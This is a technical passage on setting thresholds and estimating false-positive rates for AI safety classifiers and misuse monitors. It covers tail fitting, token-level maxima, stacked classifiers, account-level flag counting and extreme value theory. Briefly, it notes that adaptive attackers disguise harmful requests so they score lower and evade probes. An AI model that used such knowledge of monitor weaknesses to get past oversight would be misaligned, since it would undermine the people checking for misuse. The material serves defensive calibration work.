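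Giving professionals separate access can reduce the problem. Anthropic warns on its support pages that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, and it offers qualifying security professionals a version that blocks less. Moving these users to their own threshold removes many of the highest benign scores from the distribution for everyone else.

The resemblance may be more in wording than in substance. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, found that refusals depended on the surface language of a request instead of the biology. Agents could refuse a routine task because it contained suspicious keywords, yet they missed a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. The test measured refusals, not classifier scores, but a classifier that relies on the same keywords would also give legitimate researchers' requests high scores.

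A model with one Gaussian for each class also fits poorly when posts form separate clusters. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes how Facebook, now Meta, used signal detection theory to check whether human reviewers applied the same standard to posts from different groups of users. Bakalar and colleagues warned that the two-Gaussian model would give wrong thresholds if posts fell into three clusters: obviously benign, obviously violating and ambiguous.

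Suppose a reviewer sees 900 obviously benign posts, 50 obvious violations and 50 ambiguous posts, of which 25 are violations. The reviewer judges every obvious post correctly and guesses on the ambiguous ones. On average, the reviewer wrongly flags 12.5 of the 925 benign posts and misses 12.5 of the 75 violations, which gives a d′ of 3.2. With 9,000 obviously benign posts instead of 900, d′ rises to 4.0, although the reviewer still guesses on every ambiguous post. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the two-Gaussian model predicts that the reviewer would detect 6% of violations in the first case and 21% in the second. In both cases, the reviewer could detect 67% with no false positives by flagging only the obvious violations.

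### Heavier and lighter tails

The whole tail can fall more slowly than a Gaussian's when the spread of scores varies from one kind of exchange to another, even if each kind is Gaussian and all have the same mean. Suppose half of benign exchanges have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the other half have one of 1.17, so that the pooled standard deviation is 1. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 4.753 is then 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the second half.

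Two standard heavy-tailed distributions show how large the error can get. The logistic distribution looks much like a bell curve near its mean, but its tail is exponential and shrinks by a factor of about 6 with each standard deviation. The Gaussian tail shrinks by a factor of more than 200 between 4.75 and 5.75 standard deviations above the mean. Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, which eventually falls even more slowly than the logistic tail. The table gives the true rate divided by the rate from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, and includes the small group from the earlier example for comparison.

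| Distribution of benign scores | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.5 | 3.7 | 12 | 180 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.3 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 170 |
| Gaussian plus 0.1% of exchanges 3 SD higher | 1.04 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 39 |

A tail that is heavy throughout is much easier to notice than a small group. With 10,000 scores, the developer would expect 10 flags at the 0.1% threshold but find about 37 for the logistic distribution or 31 for Student's t. The excess kurtosis would be 1.2 or 1.0, at least 20 times the standard error for Gaussian scores.

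Correcting the threshold sharply reduces detection. To flag only one benign exchange in a million, the threshold would have to rise to 7.6 standard deviations above the mean for the logistic distribution and 8.7 for Student's t. If the harmful scores were Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, detection would drop from the 60% predicted by the Gaussian model to 0.4% with the logistic threshold and 0.01% with the Student's t threshold. Either rate would make the classifier useless at this false-positive rate.

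Some real measurements depart from the Gaussian at rates far less extreme than one in a million. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how strongly the internal activations of three language models pointed towards "harm" or "refusal" on 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, and recorded the threshold that flagged 1% of the prompts on each of four such scales. In a Gaussian distribution, that threshold would lie 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, but Karne's were at 2.11, 2.89, 3.44 and 3.47. At the highest of these, the Gaussian rate would be 0.026%, so the actual rate of 1% was 38 times higher.

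The scale with its 1% threshold at 2.11 standard deviations shows why one point is not enough to judge the tail. A Gaussian predicts a rate of 1.7% there, which is too high. But at 3.44, the threshold that flagged 0.1%, it predicts only 0.029%, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. If each further factor of ten required the same 1.33 standard deviations, the rate at 4.753, where a Gaussian predicts one in a million, would be about 100 in a million. This is a rough guess because only ten prompts scored above the 0.1% threshold. Karne removed conversations that WildChat had marked as toxic, but a few harmful prompts may have remained and made the tails look heavier than they are.

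The Gaussian estimate can also be far too high when the true tail is lighter or bounded. For example, programmers once approximated a Gaussian by adding 12 random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum has a standard deviation of exactly 1 and can't exceed its mean by more than 6. Its tail is about 7% smaller than the Gaussian tail at the 1% threshold. At 4.753 standard deviations above the mean, it is 34 times smaller, or about 0.03 in a million.

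A developer who relied on the Gaussian would set the threshold for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate at 4.753, when the correct threshold would be 4.33. With the same Gaussian harmful scores as before, the higher threshold would detect 60% of harmful exchanges instead of 75%. A developer who finds fewer flags than predicted at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% may be able to lower the threshold.

### Saturated scores and tied grades

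A classifier that outputs probabilities can run out of distinct numbers near 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest value below 1 is 0.996, which corresponds to log-odds of 5.5. Exchanges with true log-odds of 7 and 12 both round to exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them. In single precision, the largest value below 1 corresponds to log-odds of 16.6. Storing the log-odds instead of the probability avoids most of the rounding.

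Saturation can make individual decisions arbitrary. Karne calibrated several monitors, including gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. Its scores clustered so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was within 10⁻⁸ of 1, and numerical noise determined some of the verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests received a different verdict when Karne repeated the run, so the reported results use a majority vote over three runs. At higher target rates, the same monitor flagged 4.0% of benign prompts when the target was 5%, and 7.2% when it was 10%. This is probably because many prompts had tied scores, so no threshold gave the intended rate.

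The same defect is easier to see in whole-number grades. The lowest false-positive rate above zero is the share of benign exchanges that receive the top grade. If 0.02% of benign exchanges receive 100 out of 100, the strictest usable threshold flags 200 in a million benign exchanges. The developer could lower the rate to one in a million by flagging a random one in 200 of the exchanges with that grade, but this would let through 99.5% of the harmful ones.

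Stray grades can do as much damage as ties. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used a language model to grade conversations from 0, an extreme violation of its rules, to 100, full compliance. The model occasionally gave very low grades to safe conversations, so keeping the false-positive rate at 1% required a very low cut-off. At that false-positive rate, the grader detected 50% of unsafe conversations of a familiar kind, compared with 91% for a classifier trained on labelled examples. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, even rarer errors would determine the cut-off.

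Saturation near 0 can also ruin a Gaussian fit. A probability of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so software usually replaces it with a small fixed value. Suppose this gives half of benign exchanges log-odds of −20, and the rest follow a Gaussian with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A single Gaussian fitted to all the scores has a mean of −13 and a standard deviation of 7.1, which puts the one-in-a-million threshold at log-odds of about 21. The correct threshold is 0.9. The fitted threshold depends largely on the arbitrary replacement value of −20.

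These faults are easy to find before fitting a curve. The developer can count the distinct values among the top 1% of benign scores, check how many exchanges share the score at the threshold, and score some exchanges twice to see whether the results agree.

### Traffic that differs from the calibration sample

Even a perfect fit describes only the traffic in the sample. Karne built a second set of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chatbot conversations, using the same filters as for WildChat. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts, depending on the monitor. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. English prompts make up 46% of the WildChat set and 79% of the LMSYS set. Karne also notes that 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers where personal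 information was removed.

A change that triples a 1% false-positive rate can increase a one-in-a-million rate by a much larger factor. If the mean of Gaussian scores rises by 0.446 standard deviations, the rate at the old 1% threshold becomes 3%. The one-in-a-million threshold, which was 4.753 standard deviations above the old mean, is only 4.307 above the new one, and the rate there becomes 8.2 in a million. For a shift of this kind, the factor at one in a million is roughly the square of the factor at 1%.

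Increasing the spread of the scores instead has a greater effect. Raising the standard deviation by 24% also triples the 1% rate, but multiplies the one-in-a-million rate by 61. The table shows both calculations for the range that Karne found.

| Rate at the old 1% threshold | One-in-a-million rate multiplied by, if the mean rises | If the spread widens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.7 | 14 |
| 3.0% | 8.2 | 61 |
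| 3.6% | 12 | 118 |

It would be even worse if the new traffic included a small group with extremely high scores. If 2% of the new exchanges score above any threshold in use, the rate at the 1% threshold also roughly triples, but the rate at the one-in-a-million threshold rises to 2%, which is 20,000 times the target. Comparing the two sets of traffic at 1% alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing them at 10%, 1% and 0.1% would show whether the gap widens towards the tail.

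Some changes in traffic alter the false-positive rate too much for any such calculation to be useful. Kramár and colleagues found that one of their other probes flagged 1.0% of short benign prompts but 13.6% of very long ones made from harmless code, while another went from 1.1% to 82%. Both score a text by its highest token value or its highest running average of token values, so a longer text has more chances to score high. Kramár's team had trained these probes only on short texts. Their basic attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole text, flagged 0.3% of the short prompts and none of the 812 long ones.

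How much a change in traffic matters can depend more on the detector than on the text. Feng and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then tested the same detectors on 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The trained classifier flagged none of them. A second detector, designed to catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, combined that classifier with a measure of how unusual a conversation's internal activations were compared with safe training examples. It flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the examples used for comparison cut the rate to 7.6%, still far above the intended 1%.

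The false-positive rate can also change when only the mix of exchanges changes and each kind keeps the same score distribution. Bakalar and colleagues point out that obviously harmless posts, such as "Happy birthday!", count in the rate's denominator although no moderation system would remove them. If a chatbot's small talk grows until total benign traffic has doubled, the false-positive rate per exchange falls by almost half, but security researchers who use the service get just as many false flags as before. The rate rises when a company releases a version for laboratories or security teams, because a larger share of benign exchanges then score high.

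A developer can watch for these changes by tracking the false-positive rate separately for each language, product and text length. About 1,000 benign exchanges from each are enough for a rough comparison at the 1% threshold, where a tripled rate would mean about 30 flags instead of 10. This sample is far too small to test a one-in-a-million rate directly, but it can show which kinds of traffic need their own calibration.

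### Attackers who adapt

Scores for harmful content are even less likely to keep a fixed distribution, because people who want to misuse a model can change how they ask. Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and cite research suggesting that this may be impossible.

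A Gaussian fitted to a test set of harmful exchanges therefore describes only the attacks in that set. Suppose it gives a d′ of 5, and real attackers then learn to write requests that score one standard deviation lower. At a threshold with a one-in-a-million false-positive rate, detection falls from 60% to 23%. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful exchanges among 100 million, the system would still raise about 100 false flags, but it would catch about 226 harmful exchanges instead of 600, and precision would fall from 86% to 69%.

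Bakalar and colleagues describe how attackers could also make detection look better than it is by flooding a platform with obvious harassment, which the system catches easily. This would lower the measured share of harassment that the system misses. A detection rate is therefore informative only with a description of the attacks in the test. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the attackers' choices, as long as the threshold stays fixed and reviewers can tell disguised attacks from benign exchanges.

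## From token scores to decisions on exchanges and accounts

A decision to flag often depends on many scores, such as those of every token in a reply, of two classifiers, or of repeated checks of one conversation. A company may also count an account's flags before suspending it. Averaging jointly Gaussian scores gives another Gaussian, so the tail integral still works. Taking the highest score, or requiring several scores to pass a threshold, changes the shape of the tail even when every score is Gaussian.

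### The highest score in an exchange

Many classifiers compute a score at every token. The system flags the exchange as soon as one score reaches the threshold, which lets it stop a harmful reply partway through. The exchange's score is then the maximum of its token scores. If n token scores are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the probability that the highest exceeds x is:

P(maximum > x) = 1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ ≈ nQ(x)

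The approximation holds when nQ(x) is small. For 1,000 tokens, the maximum score has a mean of 3.24 and a standard deviation of 0.35. A developer who fitted a Gaussian to such maxima would put the one-in-a-million threshold at 4.91, where the true false-positive rate is about 450 in a million. The correct threshold is 6.00, which a single token's score exceeds with a probability of one in a billion.

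The fit fails because the maximum has a skewed distribution. One unusually high token can make the maximum high, but it is low only if all 1,000 tokens are low. As the number of tokens grows, the distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution, which has a skewness of 1.14 and an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's. A Gumbel curve with the same mean and standard deviation overcorrects, putting the threshold at 6.87, where the true rate is only 0.003 in a million. Maxima of Gaussian scores approach the Gumbel shape very slowly, and with 1,000 tokens their tail is still much thinner than the Gumbel curve's.

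This error is easy to catch. The true rate is 2.4 times the forecast at the 1% threshold and 7.5 times the forecast at the 0.1% threshold. In 10,000 benign exchanges, the developer would expect 10 flags at the 0.1% threshold but find about 75.

The developer could instead fit a curve to the token scores and multiply the tail probability by n, but this means extrapolating to a rate of one in a billion. If the token scores followed the gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1, the true rate would be 19 times the Gaussian forecast, compared with 4.5 times when each exchange has a single score from that distribution.

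Token scores within an exchange are not independent, however. A conversation about viruses may raise all of them. Suppose half of each token score's variance comes from a component that all 1,000 tokens share, and the rest is independent noise. The shared component is Gaussian and accounts for most of the variation in the maximum, so a Gaussian fits the maxima much better. A threshold set for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate using that fit has an actual rate of about 2.2 in a million, compared with 450 in a million when the scores are independent. The developer therefore needs to know how much token scores vary between exchanges and how much they vary within them.

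Longer exchanges are also more likely to be falsely flagged. If token scores are independent, an exchange of 100,000 tokens has about 100 times the false-positive rate of one with 1,000. If 1% of exchanges are that long and the rest have 1,000 tokens, the long ones produce about half of all false flags.

### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

A single stray token can trigger a false alarm, so some classifiers average neighbouring scores before taking the maximum. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on log-odds averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Harmful text should keep the score high over many consecutive tokens, while an isolated spike mostly disappears in the average. Of the window lengths they tried, about 16 worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It gives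 recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

With independent Gaussian noise, averaging 16 scores cuts the standard deviation to a quarter. For a 1,000-token exchange, the one-in-a-million threshold drops from 6.00 to about 1.5 standard deviations of a single token's score. If a harmful passage raises 16 consecutive scores by 2 of these standard deviations, the averaged classifier detects it about 98% of the time and the unaveraged one about 0.05%. If instead a single token scores 8 standard deviations higher than usual, the unaveraged classifier flags it 98% of the time and the averaged one less than 0.1%.

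Averaging helps less when neighbouring tokens have similar scores. If every pair of token scores in a window has a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 0.73 of its original value. The maximum is also still not Gaussian after averaging, because the system flags on the highest of hundreds of averages. When token scores are independent, the overlapping windows behave at this threshold like roughly 660 independent scores, so a Gaussian fitted to the maxima fails in much the same way as before.

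### Maxima over chunks and sessions

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues developed at Reflection AI and published in November 2026, scores a session with a coding agent by taking a maximum twice. For training and testing, a language model divides each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A chunk's score is its highest token log-odds. User requests and model output have separate thresholds because their benign scores are distributed differently. Each chunk's threshold is subtracted from its score, and the largest result is the session's score.

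The probe uses no moving average. Alfano and colleagues tried windows of one and four tokens, and one token worked better in validation for this design. The probe already carries information about earlier tokens from one score to the next. Its training also targets the maximum score directly by giving most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk. In benign chunks, this pushes down the scores most likely to cause a false alarm, so the top of the benign distribution may have a different shape from the rest.

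The main result uses sessions to measure false positives and chunks to measure detection. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in the validation data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model. The probe also detected 94.1% of harmful test sessions and flagged 5.44% of benign ones. With a 1% limit, it detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and 80.2% of harmful sessions.

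A session counts as detected if the probe flags any part of it, even if the flag comes too late to prevent the first harmful step. In 279 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first flag came before the first harmful chunk, and in 795 it came after.

The false-positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in entirely benign sessions. The published rates imply that these sessions had about 13 scored chunks each, so independent flags would have affected about 10% of sessions, nearly twice the actual 5.44%. The actual rate was lower mainly because flags cluster, and a benign session with any flagged chunk had two on average. The chunk rate alone would therefore understate how often users are interrupted, and multiplying it by the number of chunks would overstate the session rate here.

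Alfano and colleagues avoid both errors by setting the final thresholds on whole sessions, since one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. But each session then supplies only one observation, even if it has thousands of token scores. Their validation set had 3,846 benign sessions, and the probe flagged 38 of them at the 1% setting.

### Scoring the same conversation repeatedly

A system that checks a conversation after every turn gives a benign user many chances to trigger a flag. Suppose each check has a false-positive rate of one in a million and a conversation has 20 turns. If the scores were independent, about 20 conversations in a million would receive a false flag. Successive checks usually cover much of the same text, so their scores are correlated. With Gaussian scores and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of checks, about eight conversations in a million would receive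 a false flag.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define the false-alarm rate as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. They then choose a single threshold from complete sequences, so the calculation doesn't need a model of how the steps depend on one another. One of their two methods limits the rate on average over possible calibration sets. If R is the observed false-alarm rate in n safe sequences and ε is the target, the threshold must satisfy:

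(n / (n + 1))R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

A target of one in a million requires 999,999 safe sequences, even if none of them causes a false alarm. The other method generally needs more data, but it gives a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the rate is below the target. Schirmer and colleagues used targets from 5% to 50% in an experiment on mathematical reasoning.

With either method, the developer may have to recalibrate the threshold if users start having longer conversations. The fixed threshold did well against more complex methods that accumulate evidence over the sequence. It usually detected fewer of the wrong mathematical solutions but raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution.

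### Two classifiers in sequence

Another way to reduce false alarms is to flag an exchange only if two classifiers agree. If each flags one benign exchange in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both flag one in a million. A developer could then measure each rate with tens of thousands of exchanges and multiply the results, without extrapolating into the far tail.

But two classifiers that process the same text tend to make the same mistakes. A vaccine researcher's question, for example, may score high on both. The table gives the joint false-positive rate for two Gaussian scores, each with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

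| Correlation between the scores | Benign exchanges that both flag, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 260 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the true rate of joint flags is 54 times the product of the two classifiers' rates. For the joint rate to be one in a million, each classifier would have to flag only about one benign exchange in 20,000. The calculation also assumes that the scores are jointly Gaussian. Two scores can each be Gaussian and only modestly correlated overall, yet when one is extremely high, the other almost always is too. The developer should therefore count joint flags on benign exchanges at looser thresholds. If each classifier flags 1% of benign exchanges and the flags are independent, the expected count is 10 joint flags in 100,000 exchanges. A much larger count would rule out independence.

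Cunningham and colleagues describe Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that uses two stages mainly to save computing power. A low-compute probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The two decisions can't be independent, because the final weighted score includes the probe's score.

Two earlier designs in the same work show how little a loose first stage may reduce false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set a single classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it flagged 0.038% of live traffic. They then built a two-stage system. Its first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier, which on its own would also flag 0.1% of WildChat. If the stages had been independent, the first would have removed about 90% of the second one's flags. Instead, the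 two-stage system flagged 0.036% of live traffic, nearly the same as the single classifier. The comparison is rough because the second system used newer models. The designers also intended this result, since they set the first stage to let through the vast majority of known attacks.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system cut refusals of harmless queries by 87%, from the first system's 0.38% to 0.05% in the month-long silent trial. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, not a flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design, which flagged 0.073% of live traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that.

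### Averaging several classifiers

Averaging scores has a different effect from requiring two flags. Suppose k classifiers have equal spreads and the same d′, and their errors are independent. Averaging leaves the distance between the benign and harmful means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √k, so d′ grows by a factor of √k. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ within each class, the new value is:

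d′ₖ = d′ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

As k grows, this approaches d′/√ρ. The table starts with classifiers that have a d′ of 3 and gives the detection rate at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

| Classifiers averaged | d′ if independent | Detection | d′ at correlation 0.5 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4% | 3.00 | 4% |
| 2 | 4.24 | 30% | 3.46 | 10% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 89% | 3.79 | 17% |
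| Unlimited | no limit | approaches 100% | 4.24 | 30% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of classifiers does no better than two independent ones. Different kinds of classifier therefore help more than several copies of one kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rank correlation between their probe's scores and those of a separate language-model classifier was lower than the correlation between two such classifiers. Averaging the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. But they measured the correlation on attempted attacks. The false-positive rate depends on the correlation among benign exchanges, especially high-scoring ones, and that correlation could be quite different.

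For two equally good classifiers, averaging also detects more than requiring both to flag. With d′ = 3, independent errors and a joint false-positive rate of one in a million, requiring both flags detects 22% of harmful exchanges and averaging detects 30%. At a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 8% and 10%. Averaging keeps the size of each score, so a very high score from one classifier can make up for a slightly low score from the other. Running both classifiers on every exchange takes more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues average scores only for the exchanges that the probe escalates.

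### Requiring several flags from one account

Requiring many flags before acting against an account can bring the calculated error rate close to zero. Apple relied on this in a 2021 plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in users' iCloud photo libraries. The system used an algorithm called NeuralHash to reduce each photo to a short fingerprint, which it compared with fingerprints of known images instead of classifying the photo by its content. Apple could decrypt information about the matching photos only after an account passed a set number of matches.

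Apple's (2021) security review of the system reports 3 false matches in a test of 100 million ordinary photos. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the observed rate, although the review describes the margin as two orders of magnitude. Apple also assumed a photo library larger than any real customer's. It then chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. The review gives no time period for this figure, but a separate Apple document states it per year.

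If matches are independent, the number of false matches in a library follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of photos times the false-match rate. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* notes that the library size Apple assumed can be calculated from its figures, but doesn't calculate it. The chance of reaching a threshold of 30 false matches is one in a trillion for a library of roughly 6 million photos, and about 4 in 10⁹³ for a library of 10,000.

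Such a number reflects the independence assumption more than the system. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an assessment that Apple published, concludes that the threshold makes the rate of false alerts extremely low. It also explains that resizing, cropping or compressing a picture doesn't change its fingerprint. The system needs this property to recognize altered copies of known images, but it also means that if one innocent photo matches by accident, its copies will match too. Suppose one account in 10,000 contains a single set of 30 such copies, and the original has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. These sets alone would falsely flag one account in 10 billion, which is 100 times Apple's limit.

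False-match rates can also differ between people. Lewis objected in *Revisiting First Impressions* that Apple hadn't disclosed what kinds of photo it tested, and that the algorithm might not treat all kinds alike. Apple did test about 500,000 images of adult pornography separately and found no false matches. By the rule of three, however, that result only puts an upper limit of six in a million on the rate for such images, and this limit is higher than the rate Apple assumed.

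Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later found that false matches were much more common for some kinds of image than for others. Among 202,599 images without people, no two different images shared a fingerprint. In sets of the same number of celebrity portraits, they counted 12 false matches among the original photos and 270 among heavily blurred versions. A NeuralHash fingerprint has 96 bits, but the original portraits produced as many false matches as would be expected from a fingerprint with about 31 independent bits. Apple, which had already withdrawn the plan, reproduced the results.

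These counts can't be compared directly with Apple's 3 in 100 million, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared the portraits with one another, not with a database of illegal images. The portraits were also unusually similar, mostly celebrities facing the camera. Still, the counts show that a rate averaged over all photos may be far too low for someone whose photos are mostly of one kind.

A few such people would invalidate Apple's calculation. Suppose every account has 30,000 photos and the usual false-match rate is 3 in 100 million, but for one account in a million it is one in 1,000. The average over all photos would rise only to 3.1 in 100 million, a change far too small for Apple's test to detect. Yet the unusual accounts would have 30 false matches on average, and about half of them would reach the threshold. The system would wrongly flag about one account in 2 million, which is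 500,000 times Apple's limit.

The same problem arises when a company counts a misuse classifier's flags on each account. In the earlier example, 0.1% of exchanges came from benign users who resemble misusers and had a false-positive rate of 4%, which made the overall rate 41 in a million. Suppose this group is 0.1% of users and every user sends 1,000 exchanges. Users in the group would receive about 40 false flags each, and 95% of them would reach 30. A company that suspends accounts at 30 flags would wrongly suspend about one user in 1,050, nearly all of them people such as virologists and security researchers. If all users had the average rate and their flags were independent, the chance of 30 false flags on one account would be about 1 in 10⁷⁴.

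Apple's design also required a second, independent fingerprint to confirm the matches, and human reviewers then had to look at low-resolution versions of the images before Apple would disable an account. A company that counts misuse flags can have someone read the flagged exchanges before it suspends a user. It can also count repeated uses of one template as a single flag. This keeps copies from inflating the count, but a virologist who asks many different questions can still accumulate flags.

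To test the automated rule without assuming independence, the company has to count how many whole accounts are falsely flagged. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in a trillion would take 3 trillion benign accounts with no false flags, which is several hundred accounts for every person alive.

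## Extreme value theory for classifier scores

A developer without enough traffic to count false positives still has to extrapolate, but doesn't have to assume that all benign scores follow one bell curve. Extreme value theory, which statisticians apply to rainfall, air pollution and stock prices, models only the highest values, so the rest can have any shape. It can remove errors of a hundredfold or more in estimates of a one-in-a-million rate. But it needs far more data than a Gaussian fit, and its estimates depend heavily on one parameter, the tail index ξ.

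### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

The method rests on a theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. Pick a cut-off u and keep only the scores above it. As u rises towards the top of the range, the amounts by which these scores exceed u come closer and closer to a generalized Pareto distribution. This holds for most well-known distributions, whatever they look like below the cut-off. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare the result to the central limit theorem, which does the same for sums. Among scores above u, the share that also exceed t is approximately:

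(1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far the scores spread above the cut-off, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(t − u)/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Score n benign exchanges, using log-odds if the classifier returns probabilities.
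2. Choose a cut-off u with k scores above it, for example the top 1%.
3. Find the values of ξ and σ that make the k observed excesses most probable (maximum likelihood).
4. Calculate the false-positive rate at a threshold t as (k/n)(1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

To find the threshold for a target rate p, the developer solves the last formula for t:

t = u + (σ/ξ)[(k/(np))^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(k/(np)) if ξ = 0

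Suppose 1% of benign exchanges have log-odds above −2.5, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0. The threshold for one in a million is then −2.5 + 0.5 × ln 10,000 = 2.1. The 1% comes from counting exchanges, and the fitted curve is used to extrapolate the remaining factor of 10,000. The score can come from any process, including a maximum over tokens, as long as each exchange has one score and ties are rare.

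### What a free tail index costs

With maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k in large samples. For 100,000 scores and a cut-off at the top 1%, k is 1,000 and the standard error is about 0.03. If the developer assumes ξ = 0, the threshold for a one-in-a-million rate lies 9.2σ above the cut-off. The true rate at that threshold is 5 in a million if ξ is really 0.05, and 0.04 in a million if ξ is −0.05. These rates differ by a factor of more than 100, although both values of ξ are only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

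Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, because a fit with too low a ξ tends to have too high a σ. Even with this offset, one standard error changes the estimated rate by a factor of about 3. The table compares three methods on the same number of benign scores. It gives the typical 95% range, per million, when the true rate is one in a million and each method's assumptions hold. For the Pareto fit, the true tail is exponential above the cut-off.

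| Benign scores | Gaussian fit to all scores | Pareto fit to the top 1% | Counting flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.71 to 1.4 | 0.001 to 860 | 0 to 370 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 to 1.1 | 0.12 to 8.5 | 0 to 37 |
| 1 million | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.51 to 2.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 million | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 0.48 to 1.8 |

With 10,000 scores, the Pareto fit is useless for estimating a one-in-a-million false-positive rate. With 100,000 to a million, it is much better than counting false positives directly. A Gaussian fit reaches 17% precision with 10,000 scores. The Pareto fit needs about 4 million scores to match that, and counting needs 33 million.

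A developer who needs to stay below the target rate should add a margin for this uncertainty. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) consider prediction intervals so strict that the calibration sample is too small to set them by rank. They warn that the threshold from a Pareto fit can be too low, and suggest using the upper end of its confidence interval instead. In the example with 100,000 scores and an exponential tail, the simplest 95% limit raises the threshold from 9.2σ to 11σ above the cut-off. The expected false-positive rate then falls to about a sixth of the target, but the system misses more harmful exchanges.

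Repeated use by the same people makes the intervals wider still, and the developer can again allow for this by resampling users rather than individual scores. Hydrologists have the same problem with storms that last several days, and originally kept only the highest value from each storm.

### Why Gaussian scores appear to have an upper limit

For Gaussian scores, ξ approaches zero as the cut-off rises, but it does so extremely slowly. At any finite cut-off, a Pareto curve with a different index fits better. For a smooth distribution with density f and share S(x) above x, that index is the slope of S(x)/f(x) at the cut-off. For a standard Gaussian, with Q(x) the share above x and φ(x) the height of the curve, it is:

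ξ at cut-off x = x·Q(x)/φ(x) − 1

The formula gives −0.13 at the 99th percentile, where x is 2.326, and −0.04 at the one-in-a-million point. The value reaches −0.01 only at a cut-off that fewer than one score in 10²² exceeds. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives the approximation −1/x² for large x. It adds that the error from using the limiting value of zero shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n as the sample size n grows.

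A maximum likelihood fit uses all the scores above the cut-off, including the most extreme ones, where the index is closer to zero. For the top 1% of exact Gaussian scores, the fitted index is typically about −0.09. With 100,000 scores, that is three standard errors below zero, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the scores aren't Gaussian, or that benign scores have a hard upper limit. The fitted limit would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula would give a false-positive rate of exactly zero for any threshold above it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, write that the shape parameter of Gaussian data is negative "for all practical purposes". A negative estimate is therefore evidence against a Gaussian only if it is well below −0.09.

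The same question arises in research on human lifespan. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) points out that ages at death can appear to have a maximum when researchers use a lower cut-off, even if the distribution's tail is exponential in the limit.

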